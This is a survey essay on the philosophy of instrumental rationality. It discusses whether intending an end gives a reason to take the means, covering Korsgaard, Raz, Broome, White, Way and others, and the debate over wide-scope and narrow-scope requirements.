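Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), develops an idea of Kant's. Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. Without the qualification about reason, this would make it impossible to will an end and neglect the means. Korsgaard holds that to will an end is to commit yourself to achieving it, and so to taking the means, though you can fail to live up to that commitment. Such views are called constitutivist, because they derive a requirement from what it is to will or to act. On Korsgaard's version, the concert-goer who does not book is breaking a law that she gave herself.

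Korsgaard's account might seem to require a murderer to buy an axe once he has committed himself to killing. She avoids this by arguing that nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless there were also principles governing which ends to adopt. She thinks that to will an end, you must regard it as good in some sense and believe there is a reason to pursue it. A Kantian can then say that the murderer is wrong about his end, and that his commitment to it cannot make up for this mistake.

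But the murderer who keeps forgetting to buy an axe still seems incoherent, and it is not clear that Korsgaard can explain why. Kant's own examples include a doctor who aims to cure a patient and a poisoner who aims to kill one, and either could neglect the necessary means in the same way. Some interpreters take Kant to hold that nobody can really will an immoral end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, reason would then not require the poisoner to use poison, but his incoherence would remain unexplained. Wallace raises a similar difficulty about akratic ends, which a person can pursue coherently or incoherently even if she sees nothing good in them.

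Korsgaard's second argument is that if I always let timidity, idleness or depression distract me from my ends, my will is no different from whichever impulse is strongest at the time, and I am not really an agent. Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver object that this gives me a reason not to fail too often, but no reason to take the means on each occasion, since the concert-goer can miss one concert and still be an agent.

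Finlay and Lee go further than Korsgaard and defend the view that it is impossible to intend an end without intending the means you believe necessary. On this view, if the concert-goer does not intend to book, she no longer intends to go. The view avoids licensing bad ends by denying that the kind of irrationality we were trying to explain ever occurs. It seems more natural to say that she still intends to go and is being lazy about it.

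James Dreier argues for the special status of means-taking by adapting Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but will not draw the conclusion, and giving him more premises does not help. Similarly, if someone never takes the means to her ends, giving her the further end of being instrumentally rational does not help, because she will not take the means to that either. Dreier concludes that we must accept instrumental rationality to be receptive to reasons at all. Even if he is right, it does not follow that the murderer has a reason to buy an axe, or that the concert-goer has a reason to book. A person may need a certain disposition to respond to reasons without having a reason to do whatever that disposition leads her to do.

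### Brunero's restated objection

Smith's and Piller's replies depend on the intentions in the usual examples being defective in some way. Brunero's new version of the objection does not. It targets T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang as well as Schroeder and Korsgaard. Scanlon and Chang think that intentions give reasons only when a person has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options, and so can choose any of them without making a mistake. To succeed against this view, the objection cannot rest on evil, akratic or miscalculated decisions, so pointing out that broken tubas make bad noises would not answer it.

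Even a faultless decision could cause trouble for the view that intentions give reasons. Suppose a student has sufficient reason to become a lawyer and sufficient reason to become a doctor, and after careful thought she decides on law. If her decision adds a reason, law may now be the only career she is permitted to choose. Switching to medicine the next morning would then be a mistake, although she has invested nothing in law and medicine suits her as well as it did the day before. A defender might answer that she is free to drop the intention and lose the reason with it. But if she ought to become a lawyer, she presumably ought to keep intending to become one.

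In *Are intentions reasons?*, Brunero suggests that philosophers may accept the view of Scanlon and Chang because they confuse it with a similar, unproblematic one. A blog post, *Might Intentions Be Reasons* (2009), describes the alternative he prefers. A student has reason to carry out a whole plan for becoming a lawyer, and likewise one for becoming a doctor. Taking the law school entrance exam would be a waste of time if she did nothing else towards becoming a lawyer. Her intention to become a lawyer gives some assurance that she will do the rest, so the reason for the whole plan applies to the exam as well. She has no such reason to take the medical exam. The reason for the law plan existed before she decided, because law was already a reasonable career for her, and her intention only affects which steps that reason supports. An axe-murderer gains no reason to practise his swing, because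 he had no good reason for the murder.

The post suggests that intentions might still be reasons for adopting larger plans. Once the student intends to go to law school and has started taking the necessary steps, she seems to have more reason than before to become a lawyer. But this may be due more to the steps she has taken than to her intention, which makes the example hard to judge.

Brunero's alternative also has a difficulty. It holds that the intention matters because it helps to predict what the student will do, and White rejects a predictive role for intention in reasoning about means. But he also thinks that accounts which derive the reasons for the means directly from the reasons for the end go wrong when several options are permissible.

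## How reasons for an end become reasons for the means

If intending an end gives a person no reason to take the means to it, the reason may come instead from whatever makes the end worth pursuing. Someone with a painful tooth has a reason to phone the dentist because treatment would stop the pain, and this seems true even before she decides anything. Philosophers say that reasons *transmit* from the end to the means. This view avoids bootstrapping because a pointless end has no reasons to transmit. But philosophers disagree about which means inherit a reason and how strong that reason is, and a person's intentions are hard to leave out of the explanation.

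### The facilitative principle

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, calls his version of this idea the facilitative principle. When a person has an undefeated reason to do something, she has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to her that would make it possible. A reason is undefeated if competing reasons do not override it. Raz's example is a reason to be in Oxford. If nothing defeats it, he has reason to drive there, to take the train, to take the bus or to beg a lift from a friend. Once he has taken the train, the reasons for the other plans lapse.

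Raz treats the steps of a plan differently from the plan itself. A person's reason to take a step is conditional on her having adopted the plan, pursuing it, and still having a reasonable chance of success. Raz imagines having a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today. If a strike has grounded all flights, he still has that reason, but he has no reason to buy a plane ticket.

The principle does not mention the person's ends. Raz defends this with the example of Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She feeds the child only when its crying disturbs her, or to avoid prosecution. Even though feeding the child is not one of her ends, she plainly has a reason to do it, and it would make no sense to add that she has no reason to buy food.

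Raz then argues that the same holds for things a person may leave undone. Annabel could spend her free time reading Conrad's *Lord Jim* or reading Hardy. If she has a reason to read *Lord Jim*, she has a reason to get the book, even if she has not made reading it an end. This claim is harder to assess, because she does nothing wrong by never borrowing the book. Raz accepts that if she borrows Hardy, she need not also borrow Conrad, at least for now.

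A defeated reason for an end does not give a reason for the means. Raz imagines that he can see one of three good films today. He should see A or B rather than C, but the case for A is no better than the case for B. He then has a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, though not to buy both. He has no reason to buy a ticket for C. Its being good is still a reason to see it, but today the other films defeat that reason. He has not decided on anything yet, so his ends cannot explain why he has a reason to buy a ticket for A or B but not for C.

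Suppose he now decides on A. Raz holds that unless the decision itself strengthens the case for A, he still has a reason to buy a ticket for B. Buying a ticket for A would strengthen the case for seeing A, just as buying a nonrefundable ticket to Paris would strengthen the case for going there. If he bought a ticket for B instead, he would have a reason to change his mind and see B.

For the concert-goer, the concert is like film C. If she is right that Monday's meeting matters more, her reasons for going are defeated, and on Raz's principle she has no reason to book. Bratman and Broome would agree that she has none. But this doesn't explain why she is irrational not to book, so Raz has to explain that another way.

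### Which means inherit a reason

Kiesewetter, in *Instrumental Normativity*, defends the principle that if you ought to do something, you also ought to take any necessary means to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a well-known challenge, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter devised in 1986. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can review it only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write the review. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline.

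Kiesewetter replies that if Procrastinate ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do, since he cannot both write the review and decline it. In *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, Kiesewetter defends his position against White's criticism. His reply is a good reason not to say that Procrastinate ought to decline, but it does not show that Procrastinate has as much reason to accept as a Professor Dispatch, who would very probably write the review.

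Even if the principle is true, it covers too little because it applies only to necessary means. If a bus also goes to Oxford, nobody has to take the train, so the principle gives no reason to take the train in particular.

On a more liberal principle, a reason for an end is also a reason for anything that would help achieve it. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, object that this produces far too many reasons. They imagine a president with a mild headache who could either take a pill or launch a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. Since the missile would end the headache, the principle implies that he has a reason to launch it. Raz's restriction to undefeated reasons does not help, because nothing defeats the president's reason to get rid of his headache.

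Broome had put a similar case to Raz during their dispute about detaching reasons from conditional requirements. You have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and you could either eat the lunch in front of you or kill yourself. Broome thinks you clearly have no reason at all to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz is not convinced, because strong reasons against an act do not show that nothing counts in its favour. He suspects that the example is persuasive because the reasons against killing yourself are so strong. He asks whether Broome's conclusion would be as clear if your only reason to stay alive were to water a flower that will die within two days anyway.

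Raz adds Schroeder's point that people hear "there is a reason" as "there is a fairly weighty reason". Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that the reasons for saving a thousand valuable paintings far outweigh the reason for saving one other, yet it is not odd to say that there is a reason to save that one too. Even if one announces in advance that "reason" will include very weak reasons, it still sounds wrong to say that the president has a reason to launch the missile. This seems a fair reply to Schroeder's explanation, though it will not persuade someone who shares Raz's reaction to the flower.

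Kiesewetter and Gertken propose that the president has a reason to take some means or other to ending his headache, which does not imply that he has a reason to take every possible means. They compare his case to that of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally attractive piles of hay. The ass had conclusive reason to eat one of the piles, and eating either would have been a way of doing that, but it had no conclusive reason to eat either pile in particular. They also allow that reasons transmit to the steps of an optimal means, so the president can have a reason to take the pill.

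None of this settles how strong the inherited reason is. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, makes it proportional to how much the means raises the chance of success, compared with the worst the person could do instead:

reason for the means = weight of the end × (chance of success with the means − chance with the worst option)

Suppose that being in Oxford by noon has a weight of 10, and that staying at home, the worst option, gives no chance of it. The train is more reliable than the bus but costs more. With made-up numbers, the comparison looks like this:

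| | Chance of arriving by noon | Reason from the end | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 90% | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Bus | 60% | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The train is the better choice. If being in Oxford mattered half as much, the train's balance would be 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and the bus's would be 3 − 1 = 2, so the bus would be better. A principle that gave each means the full weight of the end would favour the bus in both cases, because it would ignore the train's greater reliability.

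Proportional principles have their own counterexamples. Kolodny ties the strength of the reason to the chance that the means will help bring about the end. Bedke imagines an incoming warhead and an interceptor, already in the air, that has an even chance of stopping it. Firing a second interceptor would raise the chance of success to 75 per cent, and sending an electromagnetic pulse would raise it to 70 per cent. The second interceptor is the better choice, but it would help only if the first missed and the second hit, which has a probability of 25 per cent. The pulse would act before either interceptor arrived and would have a 40 per cent chance of disabling the warhead. Kolodny's measure therefore seems to favour the pulse, unless, as Bedke allows, Kolodny understands "helping" very broadly.

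Bedke's own measure also has an odd result. Suppose you want to finish a paper, and going to the cinema would leave a 10 per cent chance of finishing it, a lower chance than any other option would. On Bedke's measure, going to the cinema is then not a means to finishing the paper. But if you could also go to a casino, which would leave no chance of finishing, going to the cinema becomes a means, with some reason in its favour, even though it still leaves the same 10 per cent chance. Bedke admits to being conflicted about a measure that depends so heavily on the list of options.

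If the strength of a reason to take a means depends on how likely that means is to achieve the end, a person's intentions can affect how strong the reason is. For example, a train ticket is little use to someone who is not going to board the train.

### White's dilemma

White argues that two natural accounts of reasons for means both fail. If intending an end gives a reason for the means, bootstrapping returns, and White's decision to rotate the bathroom tiles gives him a reason to tear them up. If only the value of the end counts, the account has a problem whenever a person has several permissible ends. White imagines that he could spend an afternoon either with his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worthwhile, but he has time for only one.

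Suppose he chooses the exhibition. He still has sufficient reason to see Gilly, and he would have to cross the river to see her. So he seems to have a reason to cross the river, just as he has a reason to walk south, even though crossing it would now waste his time.

*Normative Transmission and Necessary Means* (2019) defends transmission against a similar objection that it gives people reasons to buy tickets for plays they don't intend to see. Raz also partly answers it by saying that a person has reason to take a step only if she is pursuing the plan it belongs to. But this makes her intention a condition of the reason, so the value of the end no longer fully explains the reason. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that he still has a reason to buy a ticket for film B after deciding on film A, unless buying the ticket counts as the whole plan.

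Brunero and Kolodny would avoid this result by considering what an agent's intention makes likely. If White intends to see the exhibition, crossing the river is unlikely to get him to Gilly's, so he has little or no reason to cross. White objects that the strength of his reasons would then depend on what he happened to choose.

Suppose that his reason to see Gilly has a weight of 10 and his reason to see the exhibition has a weight of 8, but he has chosen the exhibition anyway. If he walks south, he is 90 per cent likely to reach the exhibition. If he walks north, he is only 10 per cent likely to reach Gilly's, given his plans. The reason to walk south then has a weight of 7.2 and the reason to walk north a weight of 1. He has far more reason to set out for the worse option because he chose it.

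A defender of the predictive view could reply that these numbers compare only the first steps. The case for the whole visit to Gilly is still stronger, by 10 to 8, so he ought to change his mind and then walk north. This seems right, provided he does not rely on a prediction of his choice while he is still making it. White worries that the predictive view lets him rely on such a prediction.

### Acting for the sake of an end

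White's proposed solution is that if a person has a reason to achieve an end, and some act is necessary for it, then she has a reason to do that act *in order to* achieve the end. Both accounts instead treat a reason for a means as a reason for a bare act, such as walking north, whatever the person's purpose. On White's view, the pleasure of seeing Gilly is a reason to walk north in order to see her, but not a reason to walk north and then turn round.

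He compares the case to a meeting that starts at nine. You have a reason to get to the office a few minutes before nine. If you do, you will also have arrived before noon, but arriving at eleven would not satisfy that reason.

White extends the principle to means that are not necessary. If he has a reason to thank you for your help, he has a reason to book a restaurant table so that he can thank you by taking you to dinner, even though he could have sent a card. But the step must not be superfluous. Giving a toast at a wedding and later doing a silly dance is, strictly speaking, sufficient for giving the toast, but his reason to give the toast is not a reason to dance.

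On this account, intentions matter but don't add weight to anything. Once White has settled on the exhibition and is not reconsidering, the question is how to get there. He has no reason to walk north in order to reach it, so doing that would be a mistake. The tiles example is not a problem for the account, because he had no reason to rotate the tiles and so has no reason to tear them up in order to do so.

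The account also explains a common judgement about excuses. Suppose there are strong moral reasons to join a protest, but going would prevent you from visiting your mother in hospital. If you skip the protest to watch repeats of *Seinfeld*, you cannot justify this by saying that you could not have done both the protest and the hospital visit.

White tests his view against an example from Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him, and his doctor would give it in revenge for a past slight. Thomson thinks it absurd that the doctor's motive should determine whether she may give the drug. It seems equally odd that her motive should affect whether the patient's pain is a reason to give it. White answers that the doctor does have a reason, but it is a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain, so if she gives it out of revenge, she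 will not have done what she had reason to do.

He finds nothing puzzling in this, but his answer is not fully satisfying. If the doctor cannot help being vindictive and nobody else is available, the patient would presumably still want the drug, and his pain still seems to be a reason for her to give it. Perhaps some reasons favour a bare act when it does good without any further steps. Crossing the river is different, because it achieves nothing unless White goes on to Gilly's.

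### Instrumental rationality as a myth

On White's account, the concert-goer has at most an outweighed reason to book in order to hear the concert, so the account does not show that she ignored a reason she should have acted on. Raz thinks that looking for such a reason is a mistake and that the fault lies in how she is functioning.

Raz calls instrumental rationality a myth, but he allows that people who neglect the means to their ends can be irrational. He also accepts that there are reasons for means, since the facilitative principle is about them.

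Raz accepts that having a goal can affect a person's reasons, but only if the goal is worth pursuing. Buying collectable stamps probably has no point for someone who does not collect them. Running a marathon on 20 August matters much more to someone who is trying to run one every day that month than to someone who merely wonders what it feels like. Raz thinks this is because some reasons apply, or apply with full strength, only to people who have the goal.

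Raz denies that there is a special form of rationality concerned with means and ends. A teacher who cares about teaching well may, through weakness of will, fail to write the detailed comments that he believes good teaching requires. The same weakness might instead have kept him from caring about teaching well, even though he believed he should. Chronic dithering can also keep people from adopting ends or from pursuing them. Raz concludes that the same standards apply to adopting ends and to pursuing them, namely those of a properly working capacity to respond to reasons.

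He can therefore call the concert-goer irrational without claiming that she has a reason to book. He says that rationality, like hearing, works automatically, and people do not need a reason to use it. If John's baby needs milk, that is John's reason to go to the shop. It would be odd to think that avoiding irrationality gives him another reason to go.

Raz also doubts that failing to intend a necessary means is always irrational. He imagines a smoker who wants to quit and believes that the only way is to stop immediately, but who is still working up the nerve. This is a weak objection to means-end coherence, which already allows for delay, as with the doctoral student's paperwork.

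David Sobel, in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005), objects that Raz's conclusion does not follow. If the same failings affect the choice of both ends and means, instrumental rationality may be broader than philosophers thought, and include following one's own advice about which ends to adopt. Sobel compares this to validity in logic. We can tell whether someone has followed her own advice without knowing whether the advice was good, just as we can often tell whether a conclusion follows without knowing whether the premises are true. Raz replies that this is playing with words, and their disagreement on this point does seem to be largely about what to call the standards.

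Sobel's other objection is more troublesome. In his example, which resembles the concert-goer's, you decide to go to a party although you think going is crazy, and then you forget to bring beer. Raz cannot easily describe this mistake as a failure to pursue what you thought was worthwhile.

In his reply to Wallace, Raz says that akratic people still see some reason for what they do. Someone who guzzles chocolate against her better judgement, for example, does so because she enjoys the taste. She therefore believes she has some reason for the means as well. This does not fit the film example. The concert-goer believes that other reasons defeat her reasons for going, and Raz holds that defeated reasons do not transmit. If she accepted his principle, she would conclude that she had no reason to book.

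In *Comment on Raz*, Wallace (2005) insists that there is a real requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends. Someone who sees that she must book now to go to the concert feels immediate pressure to book or to give up going. Wallace agrees with Raz that taking the means is part of functioning well as an agent, but he doubts that this explains the pressure. Few people think about their plans in those terms, and akratic people, who are already ignoring their own judgement about their ends, would probably not care much about falling short of an ideal of agency.

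Wallace traces the pressure to inconsistent beliefs. The concert-goer believes that she can go, that she can go only if she intends to book, and that she does not intend to book. She can restore consistency by forming the intention to book and then giving up the third belief. Otherwise, if she still thinks that booking is necessary, she has to stop believing that she can go, and so stop intending to go.

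Raz replies that inconsistency is not in itself a reason to change one's beliefs, a claim that belongs to a wider scepticism about coherence. His more specific reply seems stronger. The concert-goer may believe only that she can go *if* she takes the necessary steps, which is consistent with not intending to take them. So Wallace may be wrong about where the pressure comes from, but he is right that she feels it. It feels like having to either book or give up the concert, not like a worry about whether her capacities are working properly.

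## Wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements

The concert-goer feels that she has to either book a ticket or give up the concert. Broome solves his puzzle by building this choice into the requirement. On his view, rationality requires her not to combine intending to go, believing that she must intend to book, and not intending to book. It does not require her to book. Because her intention to go is part of this combination, it can affect whether she is rational without giving her a reason to book.

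The idea is older than Broome's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds an early version in Stephen Darwall's 1983 book *Impartial Reason*. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational because these attitudes do not fit together, but it does not follow that there is any reason to use a cleaver. Darwall therefore rejected the inference that Jo is ignoring a strong reason to use one, which would in turn suggest that people's ends give them reasons, however vile the ends are.

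Broome developed the idea in his 1999 article "Normative Requirements". He held then that you *ought* to intend the means if you intend the end, where the "ought" applied to the whole conditional. He later admitted that he had used "ought" carelessly, since it implies that people have a reason to be coherent. By 2005 he was agnostic about whether they have such a reason, and he spoke only of what rationality requires. His solution to the puzzle works whether or not they do, provided that a reason to satisfy the conditional would not also give them a reason to take the means.

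### Broome's formula

His 2005 paper contains his most careful statement of the requirement. Slightly reworded, it says that rationality requires the following of any person N. If

- N intends, at a time t, that e,
- N believes at t that e will be so only if m is so, and
- N believes at t that m will be so only if she herself intends at t that m,

then N intends at t that m.

In Broome's example, N is the Queen, t is ten o'clock at night on 2 March 2006, e is the proposition that she catches a plane at ten the next morning, and m is the proposition that she is awake at six. The requirement concerns the attitudes she has at t. If at that time she intends to catch the plane and has both beliefs, but does not intend to be awake at six, she violates the requirement then, even if an hour later she gives up her intention to catch the plane.

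The second clause limits the requirement to means she believes are necessary. Broome thinks there is a separate requirement to intend whatever you believe is the best means.

The third clause makes an exception for things the agent believes will happen whether or not she intends them. Suppose the Queen intends to get up at five to feed the corgis, and therefore believes she will be awake at six whether or not she intends to be. She can rationally intend to get up at five without intending to be awake at six. Similarly, a dentist who intends to pull a tooth can foresee that this will cause pain without being rationally required to intend the pain.

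Broome also marks "she" in this clause as reflexive, which is why "herself" appears above. This means the Queen has to believe that being awake depends on her own intention. If she had lost her memory and believed that being awake depended on the Queen's intention, without realising that she was the Queen, the requirement would not apply to her.

The third clause also answers much of Raz's complaint that people can rationally delay choosing their means. In one of Raz's examples, he decided two weeks ago to visit a friend in Covent Garden tonight, and with two hours to go he has not yet chosen how to get there. He also imagines intending to retire to the seaside in 20 years and abandoning the plan after ten, without ever having intended any means to it. He is right that neither case is irrational. But neither violates Broome's formula, because he doesn't believe in either case that a necessary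 step depends on what he intends *now*.

### The poisoner's options

Consider again the man who intends to poison his rich uncle. Let E stand for his having this intention. Let B stand for his believing that he will succeed only if he buys poison, and that he will buy it only if he now intends to. Let M stand for his intending to buy poison. R means that rationality requires whatever is in the square brackets after it, and the arrow means "if … then". There are two ways to write the requirement:

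- Wide scope: R[(E and B) → M]. Rationality requires that, if he has this end and this belief, he intends to buy poison.
- Narrow scope: (E and B) → R[M]. If he has this end and this belief, rationality requires him to intend to buy poison.

In ordinary English, "if you intend the end, you must intend the means" could express either the wide-scope or the narrow-scope requirement. The table shows how the two requirements apply to each combination of his attitudes.

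| Intends to poison his uncle | Believes he must intend to buy poison | Intends to buy poison | Wide form | Narrow form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | He satisfies it | Requires him to intend to buy poison, and he does |
| Yes | Yes | No | He violates it | Requires him to intend to buy poison, and he does not |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | He satisfies it | Requires nothing of him |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | He satisfies it | Requires nothing of him |
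| No | No | Yes or no | He satisfies it | Requires nothing of him |

He violates both forms in the second row and neither in any other row. The forms differ in what rationality requires of him while he has the murderous end and the belief. The narrow form requires him to intend to buy poison. The wide form requires only that he not be in the second row, which he can leave by intending to buy poison, giving up the murder, or ceasing to believe that he needs to buy poison. Giving up the murder is the best of these, and it satisfies the wide form.

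The wide form can also be written without a conditional, as R[not (E and B and not M)], which bans the combination. This is perhaps the clearest version, because it does not even look like an instruction to buy poison.

The wide-scope requirement is still strict. *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, by Way, gives a more innocent example. You are at a fair, intend to ride the rollercoaster, and believe that you must stand in line to do so, but you do not intend to stand in line. You are irrational, but if you ought not to be at the fair at all, your intention to ride does not make it the case that you ought to intend to stand in line. The claim that it gives you some reason to intend this is easier to believe but, like Schroeder's very weak reasons, does not explain why you are irrational. The wide-scope requirement forbids this combination of attitudes in every case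 of this kind, without implying that you ought to stand in line.

### Whether a reason detaches

Raz thinks the wide form does not avoid bootstrapping if we also say that people have reason to do what rationality requires. His argument begins like this:

1. You have reason (to take the means if you intend the end).
2. You intend the end.
3. So you have reason to take the means.

The brackets show that the reason in the first line is a reason to satisfy the whole conditional. Broome calls the inference factual detachment, because it uses a fact about you to separate the second half of the conditional from the first. If the inference is valid and the poisoner has a reason to satisfy the wide requirement, he has a reason to buy poison. Raz concludes that the requirement gives the poisoner no reason. Broome leaves that open but thinks the inference is invalid.

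Inferences of the same form fail elsewhere. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) gives an example about necessity. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. The cat is on the mat. But it does not follow that something is necessarily on the mat, because the mat might have been empty. "You have reason" may behave differently from "necessarily", but Broome claims only that anyone who detaches a reason needs an argument for doing so.

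Raz argues that if you have a reason to satisfy the conditional, you have a reason to avoid breaching it, which you would do by intending the end and not taking the means. You can avoid this by taking the means or by giving up the end. So, he says, you have a reason to take the means and a reason to give up the end. You have no reason to do both, because doing one makes the other unnecessary.

Broome points out that this argument never uses the second premise, so if it works, it seems to work even for people who do not have the end. Way draws out the consequences for a principle that says if you intend an end, you have reason to intend whatever is necessary for it. If hiring an assassin is necessary for killing the president, everyone would have a reason to intend to hire one. If you have to take all your green books off the shelf to put them on the roof, you would have a reason to intend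 to take them down, even if you have no thought of putting them on the roof.

Raz could reply that someone who does not intend to kill the president already satisfies the conditional, so any reason to hire an assassin has lapsed. Rippon denies that Raz is entitled to this reply. He imagines giving up the aim of looking after his teeth because he is frightened of the dentist, and points out that he still has a reason to look after them and so a reason to go. He does, but the reason to go seems to come from the reason to look after his teeth, not from the demand for coherence, so it seems fair to allow Raz's reply. The argument then no longer implies that everybody has a reason to hire an assassin. It implies only that people who intend to kill the president and have not yet decided to hire an assassin have a reason to do so, which is the bootstrapping Raz warned about.

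More importantly, Broome used his example of lunch and suicide to show that a reason to do one thing or another is not always a reason to do each of them. You have a reason to do one or the other, since either would keep you from being hungry. You also have a reason to eat lunch, but on his view you have no reason to kill yourself. Similarly, the poisoner might have a reason to (give up the murder or buy poison) and a reason to give up the murder, but no reason to buy poison.

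In his rejoinder, Raz says that people have reason to do whatever would bring them into conformity with the reasons they have, and that this presumption holds even for suicide as a way to avoid hunger unless something defeats it. On his view, neither strong reasons against killing yourself nor a better way to avoid hunger can defeat it. Raz considers the reply that a dead person does not count as "not hungry", but he points out that this would not help with other cases, such as killing his aunt to get the bus fare home. He does accept that when you ought to do A or B only because you ought to do A, you may have no reason to do B.

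If Raz is right about suicide, however, his argument against Broome loses much of its force. Kolodny and Brunero (2023), in *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, consider someone who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. Raz's principle implies that if there is a reason to be coherent, this person has a reason to intend the killing. Raz's argument depends on that result being unacceptable. But if we can accept, as Raz does, a tiny, hugely outweighed reason to kill ourselves to avoid hunger, we can accept a similar reason here, and Raz cannot easily call it absurd.

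Rippon thinks that the English word "or" explains why Raz's step looks natural. Instructions on a ready meal may say to microwave it for four minutes or bake it for thirty. Anyone who follows them has a reason to microwave the meal and a reason to bake it, though not to do both. Similarly, "You can have milk or lemon in your tea" means that you can have milk and that you can have lemon. In logic, "A or B" means only that at least one is true. When we restate a reason to satisfy a conditional as a reason "to give up the end or take the means", we read "or" as we do in the ready-meal instructions and assume that there is a reason for each.

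Rippon's counterexample uses a general reason to speak the language of whatever country you are in. This includes a reason to (speak French if you are in France). Rippon was in England, and he thought it absurd that this gave him a reason to speak French there or to stay out of France.

The example does not quite settle the matter, because Rippon already satisfied the conditional by being in England, so Raz could say that the reason to speak French had lapsed. The poisoner is more like a visitor to Paris who is speaking English, and we would naturally say that this visitor has a reason to speak French. But we may judge this because speaking French in Paris is useful and polite, and buying poison has no similar merit. Rippon's other examples are better evidence. He may, for example, have a reason to tell a joke at dinner without having any reason to tell a racist one, even though telling a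 racist joke would be a way of telling a joke.

Raz also says that taking the means is intelligible, because we can understand why someone would act to conform to a reason. Broome replies that an act can be intelligible when there is no reason for it, as when a person falsely believes there is one. Broome's reply seems right, and it leaves Raz relying on his general principle about conforming to reasons. Even if that principle is true, it does not undermine the requirement itself, because it is only about reasons. Nobody in this dispute claims that when rationality requires you to do A or B, it also requires you to do A.

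### Three ways to become coherent

Critics of the wide form also object that it treats too many responses alike. The concert-goer can satisfy it by intending to book, by giving up the concert, or by coming to believe that she does not need a ticket. If she comes to believe this only because she cannot be bothered to book, she seems to have made things worse. Giving up the concert also seems more like escaping a demand than meeting one, as Schroeder's comparison with release from a promise suggests.

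Schroeder's main example is about moral beliefs. Someone who believes she ought to do something but does not intend to do it could follow her conscience or drop the belief because she is not going to act on it. He calls the second response rationalisation and regards it as a vice. Yet he says it satisfies the wide-scope requirement just as well as the first.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brunero, Way and Broome all reply that rationality also has rules about which attitudes a person may base on which others. Way's *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* explains why we need such rules in any case. Good evidence may make it rational for you to believe something, but you are not rational in believing it if you believe it out of wishful thinking. Satisfying a requirement of coherence is therefore only part of being rational, and someone who rationalises becomes coherent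 on a bad basis.

Way offers two accounts of what makes a basis bad. On the first, good bases are like valid arguments, which never lead from truths to a falsehood. If you ought to do something, it is correct to intend to do it. But it can be true both that you won't do something and that you ought to, so believing that you won't is a poor basis for giving up the belief that you ought to. On the second account, a belief is a good basis for changing an attitude only if what you believe would, if true, be a reason for the change. The fact that the concert-goer isn't going to book is no evidence that the hall will let her in without a ticket, so it is no reason for her to stop believing that she needs one.

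These accounts deal well with changing one's beliefs about the means, but less clearly with giving up the end. Way says that dropping an end because one is not going to take the means is usually irresolute. But if the concert-goer knows she is not going to book, she knows she will not get in, and this seems a good reason to stop planning her evening around the concert. She was at fault earlier, when she let laziness keep her from booking.

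Schroeder anticipated a reply of this kind and argued that it turns the wide-scope requirement into a narrow-scope one. If a separate rule forbids you to give up your belief about what you ought to do, you can follow that rule and be coherent only by forming the intention, so rationality seems to require the intention. Way answers that his rule only forbids you to give up the belief *because* you are not going to act on it. You can still give it up for a better reason, so rationality need not require the intention.

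We also need a requirement on combinations of attitudes, because the rules about bases do not explain every failure. Someone who fails to act on her conscience may not have based any attitude on another. The concert-goer may have reached her end and her belief about tickets in ordinary ways and lack only an intention. On Way's view, violating the requirement on combinations always makes you irrational, but satisfying it does not guarantee that you are rational.

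In his other paper, Way also proposes a version of the requirement on which giving up the belief about means is not a way of satisfying it:

B → R[E → M]

On this version, if you believe that a means is necessary, rationality requires you to intend it if you intend the end. The requirement no longer applies once you stop believing that the means is necessary, so giving up the belief is not a way of complying with it. This fits our judgement about the concert-goer, but the version is less plausible when the belief is crazy. Suppose someone who intends to fly to Rome believes that she must sacrifice a goat to get there. The sensible response is to give up the belief, yet on Way's version she can comply only by intending to sacrifice the goat or giving up her intention to fly.

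Rippon discusses a man who abandons each of his ends as soon as he notices what it would take to achieve it. This man never violates the wide-scope requirement, but his practical reasoning is still poor. Rippon's explanation is that people usually have good reasons for some of their ends. A reason to have an end, combined with a reason not to have the end without taking the means, gives a reason to take the means. So the man keeps failing to do things he has reason to do. This explanation works if his ends were worth keeping. But if he drops a long series of pointless ends out of laziness, he may still seem irresolute, and the explanation does not cover that case.

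### States and processes

Niko Kolodny believes that this dispute depends on what kind of thing a rational requirement governs. A state requirement bans a combination of attitudes, while a process requirement concerns how a person should form, keep or revise her attitudes from now on. In Kolodny's example, which Way quotes, lightning knocks one of two inconsistent beliefs out of his head. He is now in a better state, but he did not get there by a rational process, such as revising the belief in light of evidence.

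Kolodny thinks the argument about scope is not worth having if requirements govern states. If the poisoner in the table gives up the murder, he satisfies the wide form of the requirement, while the narrow form does not apply to him. Either way, he violates no requirement. According to Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, people may have thought the difference important because they were thinking about processes.

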